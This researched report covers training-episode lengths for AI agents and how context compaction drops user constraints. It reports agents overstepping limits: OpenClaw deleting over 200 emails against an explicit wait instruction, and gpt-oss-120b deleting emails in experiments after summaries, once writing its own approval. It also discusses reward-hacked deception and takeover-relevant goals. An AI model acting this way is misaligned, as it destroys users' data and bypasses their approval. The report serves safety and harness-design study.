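Five reports illustrate some of the limits developers set in reinforcement learning. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained their AppWorld agent in early 2025. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) and the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describe agents that search for information. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained programming agents that could summarize their context up to three times per run. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reproduce machine-learning papers, a task that can take more than 12 hours, and limited its runs by clock time.

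For agents in use, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works in interactive sessions after a user's request before it stops. The table also includes the main session in Ding and colleagues' persona tests and OpenAI's July 2026 description of long-running models.

| Run | Training or use | Length |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentGym-RL*, search tasks | Training | Up to 5 or 10 turns |
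| Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, AppWorld | Training | Up to 40 interactions and 32K tokens |
| *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* | Training | Up to 32K, 48K or 64K tokens |
| Li, Hou and colleagues, without compaction | Training | Up to 160K tokens |
| Li, Hou and colleagues, with compaction | Training | Up to 80K tokens at a time, 320K in total |
| Liu, Ma and colleagues | Training | Up to 2, 4 and finally 6 hours |
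| Claude Code, median turn | Use | About 45 seconds |
| Claude Code, 99.9th percentile | Use | Over 45 minutes in early January 2026, later about 42 |
| Main session in Ding and colleagues' tests | Use | 9,643 agent steps in 1,242 user turns |
| OpenAI's long-running models | Use | "hours, days, or even weeks" |

An agent's record carries over from one turn to the next, at least in summarized form, so the Claude Code figures for single turns understate its length. Only one turn in a thousand lasts longer than about 45 minutes, well within the six-hour limit in *KLong*. But the session in Ding and colleagues' tests had roughly 240 times as many steps as the longest AppWorld episode, even though it averaged only about eight agent steps per user turn.

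Other published reports may give higher limits than these five. The leading laboratories mostly don't publish their limits, and OpenAI's post doesn't give the length of any training run. Li, Hou and colleagues write that their method was used in training GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion weights, but the limits in their paper apply to two smaller models.

### The claim of "a week at most"

The one-week limit sometimes quoted for reinforcement learning at the leading laboratories comes from an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Rohin Shah, head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. In the episode's summary, the interviewer, Wiblin, gives the limit as "for now, we're running it over a week at most." The transcript is less definite. Shah says that developers won't do reinforcement learning over one-year runs and that "maybe" they will do it over "a week or a month at most." He also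 stresses that he isn't speaking for Google DeepMind. The week is therefore one well-placed researcher's guess at an upper limit, and it doesn't show how long anyone's training runs are.

Week-long episodes would also be difficult to train on. If every update waits for its episodes to finish, 90 updates take about three weeks with six-hour episodes and 90 weeks with week-long ones. Developers can update the weights while episodes are still in progress, but then an outdated version of the model has produced part of each episode.

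Shah mentioned the limit because it affects the goals a model might learn. If developers accidentally reward deception in week-long runs, he expects the model to learn to get a high score by the end of the week, which is very different from a long-term goal that would give it a reason to take over the world. He accepts that deception learned on short tasks might generalize to long ones, though he doesn't expect it by default. His argument therefore depends on how behavior transfers from short runs to long ones, as does the reliability of agents in ordinary use.

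### Why short training might be enough

A harness can keep every context within the length that the model trained on. *ECHO* (2026) writes this condition as

|c_t| ≤ B,

where |c_t| is the length of the context at step t and B is the maximum. With compaction or pruning, the condition can hold at step 10,000 as well as at step 10. If the right action depends mainly on the recent state and a short account of earlier work, the model might continue almost indefinitely.

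The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates graphical interfaces and learns from long runs without processing long sequences. Each training example contains a single step with a fixed window of recent responses, but its advantage comes from the result of the whole run.

Liu, Ma and colleagues did something similar in their imitation stage. They recorded thousands of long runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and cut them into overlapping pieces that fit the context window. Each piece began with the task and the part of the run where the agent read the paper. After training on these pieces, the model averaged 733 steps in tests, up from 115, and worked for 8.9 hours, up from 1.5. Its score on PaperBench, a test of reproducing 20 papers, rose from 38.6 to 55.9. This is good evidence that short training sequences can produce long runs, but it doesn't show that short episodes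 would be enough, because the pieces came from complete runs and included their late stages.

Some problems also appear early enough to occur within short episodes. Three of the four Claude models that Ding and colleagues measured closely had shifted in persona within 25 steps, fewer than the 40 interactions of an AppWorld episode. Training on episodes of that length could correct such a shift if the reward depended on it.

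### Tests beyond the training limit

Li, Hou and colleagues trained two models without compaction, in a single context of 64K or 80K tokens. They tested each model at that limit and with up to three compactions, which allowed runs about four times as long. The table gives the percentage of 200 sampled SWE-Bench Verified problems that each model solved.

| Model and training | One context | With compaction |
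|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, before reinforcement learning | 47.3 | 50.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, after | 52.5 | 48.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, before reinforcement learning | 57.8 | 59.8 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, after | 58.3 | 62.5 |

Training on shorter runs also helped GLM-4.5-Air, the larger model, on longer ones. GLM-4.7-Flash improved on short runs but did slightly worse on long ones than before training. Both models did best when trained with compaction, at 56.0 and 66.4 percent. The longer tests allowed more steps than training did and also required the model to write and use summaries, which it hadn't practiced. Either difference could have caused the smaller model's decline.

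Another comparison used no summaries in the test. GLM-4.5-Air, trained with compaction and at most 80K tokens in its context, solved 61.8 percent of the problems when it worked in a single 160K context. It had solved 59.5 percent before training, and a version trained at 160K solved 64.0 percent. Training on shorter contexts therefore gave about half the gain of training at the full length. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the model trained on shorter contexts scored slightly higher than the one trained at 160K, 24.2 percent against 22.1 percent.

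*KLong* tests whether reinforcement learning on shorter runs transfers to longer ones. The harness stopped each training run after two hours at first, then four, then six, and another model scored whatever code the agent had written. All three limits were shorter than typical use, since the agent worked for 8.9 hours on average in tests before this stage. The agent's score rose from 55.9 to 57.3 after training with the two-hour limit, 58.7 with four hours and 62.6 with six. Even the two-hour limit may have helped a little, but the benefit of longer episodes is uncertain because the model trained with the six-hour limit had probably also received the most training.

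The gains from reinforcement learning transferred less well to a different kind of long task. Before this training, the agent did better than the median human competitor in five of 22 machine-learning contests and won one bronze medal. Afterwards, it did better than the median in six and won a gold and a bronze.

Training on long texts may also transfer to web search. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) trained a small search agent by reinforcement learning on questions about long contexts. Its scores rose by 4.8 points on GAIA and 7.0 on BrowseComp, two tests that involve web search. The paper calls these results preliminary.

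A context limit during training can also change how a model works. In the *Tongyi DeepResearch* experiments, responses became longer during training with a 64K limit and shorter with a 32K limit. The developers had chosen the tasks using a model with a 64K context, so the 32K model probably ran out of context on many of them and received no reward. They regard its shorter responses as a sign of efficiency, but a model that has learned to finish quickly may also stop too early when it has a longer context.

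Setting a high turn limit from the start can destabilize training. In *AgentGym-RL*, training with a limit of ten turns improved faster at first than training with five, then collapsed, while the five-turn version stayed stable but stopped improving. *AgentGym-RL* therefore starts with a short limit and raises it in stages.

### States that only long runs reach

Short training runs can include rare events if there are enough of them. Suppose a server fails to respond at one step in 1,000, regardless of what happened earlier. If the 259,200 training runs in *Explore More, Drift Less* had 40 steps each, they would contain about 10,000 such failures.

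Problems that build up over many steps, by contrast, can be rare in short training runs. Suppose the agent forgets to stop a background program at one step in 1,000, and the computer becomes unreliable once three are running. The chance of reaching that point within 40 steps is about 1 in 100,000, so the same training would include only two or three such runs. In a session of 9,643 steps, the chance is 99.6 percent. Some states cannot occur in short runs at all. If each step fills a thousandth of the disk, a 40-step episode that starts with an empty disk will fill only 4 percent of it.

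Compaction doesn't solve this, because it shortens the text but doesn't stop programs, free disk space or take back emails. The summaries can also become unfamiliar to the model. Li, Hou and colleagues allowed at most three compactions in training, so a model never had to work from a tenth summary based partly on the ninth.

Developers could start short episodes from a late state instead. They would save the record and the files from step 5,000 of a long run, restore them many times, and train the model on the next 40 steps. This is practical for an isolated software project but much harder for an agent that works with a real mailbox, because the people it wrote to have already replied.

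OpenAI's experience also suggests that short tests miss important behavior. Its existing evaluations had not revealed failures that appeared when it used its long-running model internally on a limited basis. In some of these failures, each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI concluded that evaluations should match the length of runs in real use. However, the new model was also more persistent than earlier ones, which tended to stop at obstacles, so persistence as well as run length may have contributed to the failures.

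## Summaries, pruning and fresh starts

Compaction replaces older text in a long run, usually with a summary that the model writes, to keep the run within the context length the model was trained on. This can also remove old mistakes that the model might otherwise repeat. But a summary can leave out something the agent still needs, such as a rule, and the agent usually can't tell from the summary that anything is missing.

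### One compaction, step by step

Compaction begins when the history passes a set size, usually 90 to 95 percent of the context window according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). The harness then sends the model the history and prompts it to write a summary. In OpenCode, the open-source harness used in that paper, the summary is meant to cover what the agent has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing and what comes next. It is also meant to include the user's lasting requests, constraints and preferences.

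The summary then replaces the history. The new context contains the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. A rule the user stated in the first message remains in the context only if the summary repeats it.

In the earlier example, an agent had to free up disk space without deleting anything the auditors had asked for. A good summary might include both the user's rule and the fact that the auditors had asked for `exports/2023`. These two facts would then be next to each other, whereas about 80,000 tokens had separated the rule from the decision. A bad summary might include only the facts that the disk is full and that `exports/2023` is the largest folder. The model then can't find the rule, however good its attention is.

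Each later compaction summarizes a context that already contains the previous summary, so a lost rule stays lost unless something restates it. Agents often keep the full record in storage, and a harness could in principle summarize it afresh every time. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) estimates that with Claude Fable 5, summarizing 800,000 tokens of history in 100,000 tokens would cost $13 and take more than 26 minutes for a single user request. Most summaries are far shorter, but the model would still have to read the whole history each time.

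### The summary as a document

The text a model reads after compaction is short, but few documents on the web resemble it. The closest is probably the note a nurse or an engineer leaves for the next shift, and organizations rarely publish those. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the compaction prompt used by OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. The prompt calls for a checkpoint that another language model can use to continue the work, with headings such as "Goal", "Constraints & Preferences", "Progress" and "Next Steps".

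Compaction brings the input closer in length to the model's training text, but makes it differ more in who wrote it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, records of 100,000 tokens shrank by a factor of 182 on average. The original record mixed the user's words and program outputs with the model's own text, whereas the summary is entirely the model's account of its own work. If the model wrongly writes that the tests pass, the error message that would contradict it is no longer in the input.

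A summary also changes the evidence a model might use to infer what kind of author it is continuing. If models do make this inference, reducing ten failed repairs to one line should make an eleventh failure less likely. But summarizing doesn't restore everything, since compaction did not reset the persona in Ding and colleagues' sessions.

### Other ways to shorten the record

Harnesses can also remove text without summarizing it, or keep a copy outside the context. The table compares four methods.

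| Method | What leaves the context | What it can help with | What it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary by the model | The whole conversation | Length, clutter, old mistakes | Lost rules and details, errors in the summary |
| Clearing old tool outputs | Outputs beyond a set age or amount | Length due to large files and listings | Repeated work, lost results |
| Summary with a full copy on disk | The whole conversation, but the agent can search the copy | Recovering lost details | Extra reading, or none if the agent doesn't notice a gap |
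| Restart from notes and files | The whole conversation | Old mistakes, drift | Lost reasons, repeated failures |

Clearing tool outputs, also called pruning or masking, needs no extra call to the model. In the version Salle and colleagues tested, the harness keeps the latest exchange and about 40,000 tokens of recent outputs, and replaces older outputs with a short placeholder. The tool calls remain, so the context still shows that the model opened a file, but not what the file contained. The model can usually open the file again, but it can't recover the output of a command that gives a different result each time.

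Pruning alone keeps the user's messages, including any rules in them, but it could remove rules that the agent read from a file, like the policy file in Gamage's experiment. Tool calls and the model's remarks also keep accumulating, so a long enough run will still need a summary.

Salle and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Lindenbauer and others compared masking with summarizing on SWE-Bench Verified. Agents solved about as many problems with masking as with summarizing, and masking cost less. The runs were much shorter than in Salle and colleagues' own study, and both methods kept the original task in the context. The comparison is therefore a good reason to try masking first on short programming tasks, but it couldn't show whether rules were lost.

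### Benchmark scores after many compactions

Salle and colleagues gave four models much longer tasks. In PaperBench, an agent reproduces a research paper; in ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program it can run but whose source code it can't read; and in PostTrainBench, it trains a small language model. They used three papers, two programs and six training tasks, and ran each task twice in each setting. They triggered compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

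The threshold made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its context about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and about twice at the highest. Opus 4.6 averaged 0.7 compactions per run at the highest threshold, so some runs had none. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, did worse with early compaction. It scored 0.38 on PaperBench with a threshold of 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 with thresholds of 260,000 and above. The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rarely filled enough context to trigger compaction.

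No method clearly did better than an ordinary summary by the same model. Pruning combined with summaries scored about the same on PaperBench. Saving a full copy on disk also made little difference for the two models with million-token context windows, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. When the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 0.38 to 0.18, but Opus 4.6's showed no clear drop. Each setting had only six PaperBench runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

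The researchers argue that these benchmarks suit compaction unusually well because the goal never changes, no user adds instructions, and the agent can reread its work, which stays on disk. Results on other tasks fit this explanation. In a study the researchers cite, an agent built on GPT-5 used compaction and scored 70.5 on a web-search benchmark but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of the input.

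### Rules that a summary leaves out

An agent's score can stay the same even after its summaries drop the rules it was given. In ProgramBench, the first message forbids copying the original program, using the internet and building on someone else's implementation. Salle and colleagues had a model check whether each summary still stated these three rules. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Part of this rise may come from the GPT models producing more of the later summaries, because they compacted more often and omitted more rules. Averaged over all compactions, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

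The model had been explicitly asked to include lasting constraints in its summary. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writes down what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without the rules, though perhaps not correctly.

They also examined 44 real programming sessions from SWE-chat, in which users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary kept 81 percent of them. It lost 6 percent of the constraints that described a feature to build, but 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. A second judge put the overall loss at 24.5 percent instead of 19, but found the same contrast between features and the other two kinds. The agent can often rediscover a required feature in its own code, but no file shows that the user wanted to review each change first.

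The harm from these losses is less certain. In ProgramBench, agents later broke a rule in 0.6 percent of cases where the summary had omitted it and 0.3 percent of cases where the summary had kept it. In SWE-chat, the rates were 29 and 19 percent among constraints that became relevant again. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Ten of the 12 Opus 4.6 runs that broke a ProgramBench rule did so before the first compaction, so a lost rule can't have been the cause in those ten.

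### The deleted inbox

An incident in February 2026 shows how a lost instruction could do damage. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had let OpenClaw manage a test inbox for weeks without trouble. According to TechBriefly (2026), she then connected it to her main inbox and asked what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." It deleted more than 200 emails, in what she described as a "speedrun" (Fortune, 2026). She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

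LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the large inbox triggered compaction and that the failure occurred during it. This would explain why the agent had behaved well on the test inbox, if that inbox was small enough never to need a summary. The explanation is plausible but hard to confirm without seeing the summary the agent was working from.

Wang and colleagues based an experiment on the incident. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The emails came to about 157,000 tokens, and the harness compacted the context into a summary once it passed 100,000 tokens. The researchers generated 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, sending neutral messages such as "Keep going" and never approving a deletion.

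The agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. Only 25 sessions continued from a summary that still contained the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8 percent), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37 percent). The sessions shared only 20 different summaries, so they are weaker evidence than 100 independent runs.

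Restating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. In one failure, the agent itself wrote what looked like approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. In the session the paper illustrates, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. Even if the instruction is restated, such a summary still gives the agent a conflicting description of the task.

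### Which rules survive

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 constraints, such as using metric units and showing each email before sending it, in long chats, tool-use sessions and research runs. On average, only 17 percent survived compaction. Most of the tested models were small. The results for GPT-5.4-mini ranged from 7 to 98 percent. As expected, keeping only the five latest turns preserved almost nothing, because the rule was in the first message. The chats were also a hard case, because each one joined about 128 separate conversations.

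In real programming runs, no method kept more than 28.6 percent of the constraints taken from the original problem reports, far below the 81 percent kept in SWE-chat. The SWE-chat summaries came from Claude Code, probably with stronger models, and more than a third of the constraints there described features, a type that summaries rarely lose. Neither percentage is likely to hold for agents in general.

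Whether a rule survives summarization depends on both the length of the record and the rule's position in it. When gpt-oss-120b summarized 100,000-token tool-use records using OpenClaw's request, the summaries kept 36 percent of rules from the first user message, 57 percent from the middle and 80 percent from the last message. With 50,000-token records, the share kept from the first message rose to 59 percent, while the share from the last hardly changed. The request for a summary comes at the end, so the earliest rules are farthest from it. Marking a rule as important or repeating it helped only to a limited extent.

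The choice of summarizer can matter more than the choice of agent. In Chen's tests of workplace rules in *Governance Decay*, compaction raised the violation rate from 0 to 30 percent. The rate was 47 percent for models that had never received a rule. In a comparison of three models, agents broke the rule in 7 to 13 percent of trials when they worked from GLM-5.1's summaries, and in 33 to 93 percent when they worked from DeepSeek's or Claude's. GLM-5.1 itself broke the rule in 7 percent of trials with its own summary and 53 percent with DeepSeek's.

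Chen also edited summaries for GLM. GLM broke the rule in 60 percent of trials when the summary omitted the rule, and in none when Chen put it back. This is good evidence that the omission itself causes violations. Omitting a rule mattered mainly when a model had no other reason to follow it. Violations rose by 50 points for rules of this kind, such as a spending limit, compared with 6 points for prohibitions that models often respect anyway, such as a ban on revealing a customer's personal data.

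These results seem to conflict with the small and uncertain effect in ProgramBench. A simple decomposition helps to reconcile them:

P(violation due to a lost rule) = P(rule lost) × P(it becomes relevant | lost) × P(model breaks it | lost and relevant).

Chen's scenarios set the second factor to one, because every trial ends with a prohibited request. In ordinary work, most rules don't come up between one compaction and the next. Chen also set very tight limits on summary length. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 percent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 percent. The 30 percent figure is therefore more useful as a warning than as an estimate of how often violations happen in ordinary work. But violations rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78 percent after four rounds.

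### How much a summary can hold

Better summaries can preserve rules, but some information can't fit into a short text at all. Tirmazi and colleagues make this precise with a problem from computer science, one-way communication. Alice knows the whole record and sends Bob a single message. Bob then receives a question, which Alice couldn't foresee, and has to answer it from her message alone. For a given set of possible questions and a permitted error rate ε, their main theorem states that

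B_min(ε) = R(ε),

where B_min is the length in bits of the shortest summary that is good enough and R is the length of the shortest message that is good enough in Alice and Bob's problem. The proof consists of showing that the two problems are the same. Writing the summary is Alice's job, and answering from it is Bob's. The theorem is useful because researchers have already worked out R for many kinds of question, and no prompt or model can do better than these limits.

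Suppose an agent has sorted 10,000 emails into "keep" and "delete" with no pattern, and the user may later ask about any one of them. There are 2^10,000 ways to sort them. If two of these led to the same summary, the agent would give the same answers for both, and at least one answer would be wrong. So the summary needs at least 10,000 bits. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each token can carry at most 17.6 bits, so even a perfectly efficient code would need about 570 tokens. At two bits per token, the figure for ordinary prose in the newspaper example, the summary would need about 5,000.

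If the agent had deleted all newsletters and nothing else, one sentence would be enough to record that. A single rule is also short. Chen's was about 47 tokens, so it fits in a summary of several hundred words. The theorem explains why summaries lose large amounts of irregular detail, but not why they lose rules.

Tirmazi and colleagues also prove that writing new text can be more efficient than pruning, which keeps selected pieces of the old text. Suppose the record contains some of 1,024 possible items, each with a 10-bit name. Keeping the names may take 10,240 bits, while a checklist with one bit for each possible item takes 1,024.

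Language models fall far short of this efficiency. The researchers put 15,000 items in a context and used Anthropic's compaction service to summarize it, specifying that later questions would only be about whether an item was in the set. Answers based on the summary were barely better than guessing. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure that records which items are in a set but gives some false positives, did much better at the same size.

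The theorem covers one compaction and assumes the agent can consult only the summary. Further compactions can only lose more information. An agent can get around the limit by using files, because once it has saved its list of 10,000 decisions, it only needs to remember where the list is.

### Keeping rules outside the summary

Since rules are short, a harness can store them separately and add them back after every compaction. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copy any lasting constraint into a list. The list contained 90 to 95 percent of the constraints, depending on the type of session. They then asked a model to choose between an action that followed the constraint and one that broke it. With the summary alone, it chose correctly in about 54 percent of cases, little better than chance. With the list, it chose correctly in 93 to 96 percent.

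The extraction was fast, taking at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens. But the small model processes only the user's messages, so it would miss a rule in a policy file. The procedure as described has no step for removing constraints, so the list could also keep a rule that the user has since withdrawn.

Chen similarly inserted the exact text of the rule after each compaction, which reduced violations to zero in all seven models. In a separate test with three models, the agents still carried out 99 percent of permitted requests. Putting the rule in the system message worked equally well when the harness did not compact that message. Both methods require someone to have already identified the rule.

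An agent can disobey a rule even when the rule stays in the context, as the 13 sessions with a restated instruction show. Wang and colleagues' deletion tool ran without a separate approval step. If the harness had required the user to approve each deletion, the inbox would have been safe whatever the summary contained.

### Training with summaries

Developers can also make summaries familiar to a model by training it on them. Salle and colleagues list several examples. Cursor, which makes programming tools, trains its Composer model by reinforcement learning on runs that include the model's own summaries. ReSum trains a separate model to write the summaries, then uses reinforcement learning to teach the agent to reason from them. In MemAgent, the model learns to maintain a fixed-length memory while reading a long input.

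Li, Hou and colleagues' results suggest that practice with compaction helps, since both their models solved the most problems after training with it. A lack of practice might explain why GPT-5.3-Codex handled early compaction less well than newer models did, though Salle and colleagues can't separate the effect of practice from a general difference in ability.

But if a run earns the same reward whether or not the agent follows an instruction to ask before deleting something, reinforcement learning doesn't train the model to keep that instruction in its summary. Developers would need tasks in which an early rule matters after several compactions and breaking it lowers the reward.

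### Starting again from notes and files

In a restart, the harness ends the session and opens a new one with the original instructions. The agent reads the project's files and any notes it has saved, then continues. It gets the instructions in their original wording rather than through a series of summaries, and it no longer has the old conversation in its context to copy.

In the fund-manager simulation, clearing the context but keeping the portfolio worked much like a restart, and it stopped drift from growing with the length of the earlier phase. Models also do much better when they receive all the information at once. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, independent attempts worked better than repeated revision. None of these experiments compared a restart with a good summary on a long agent task.

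In Salle and colleagues' ProgramBench runs, nearly everything the agent had achieved was in files, and even GPT-5.3-Codex did about equally well at every compaction threshold. A restart should work well under these conditions, since a new session could presumably continue from those files too.

Files are less useful for recording what didn't work. An agent may spend three hours on an approach, delete the code and restart with no trace of the attempt. It also loses any instruction the user gave halfway through, unless the harness saves it. After a restart, an inbox like Yue's would still contain the emails, but not the instruction to wait for approval. The agent could write both failed attempts and instructions into its notes, but it would have to judge what will matter later, and that judgment also goes wrong in summaries. For instructions, the harness can avoid this problem by saving every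 user message word for word, which takes little space because users usually write far less than the agent and its tools do.
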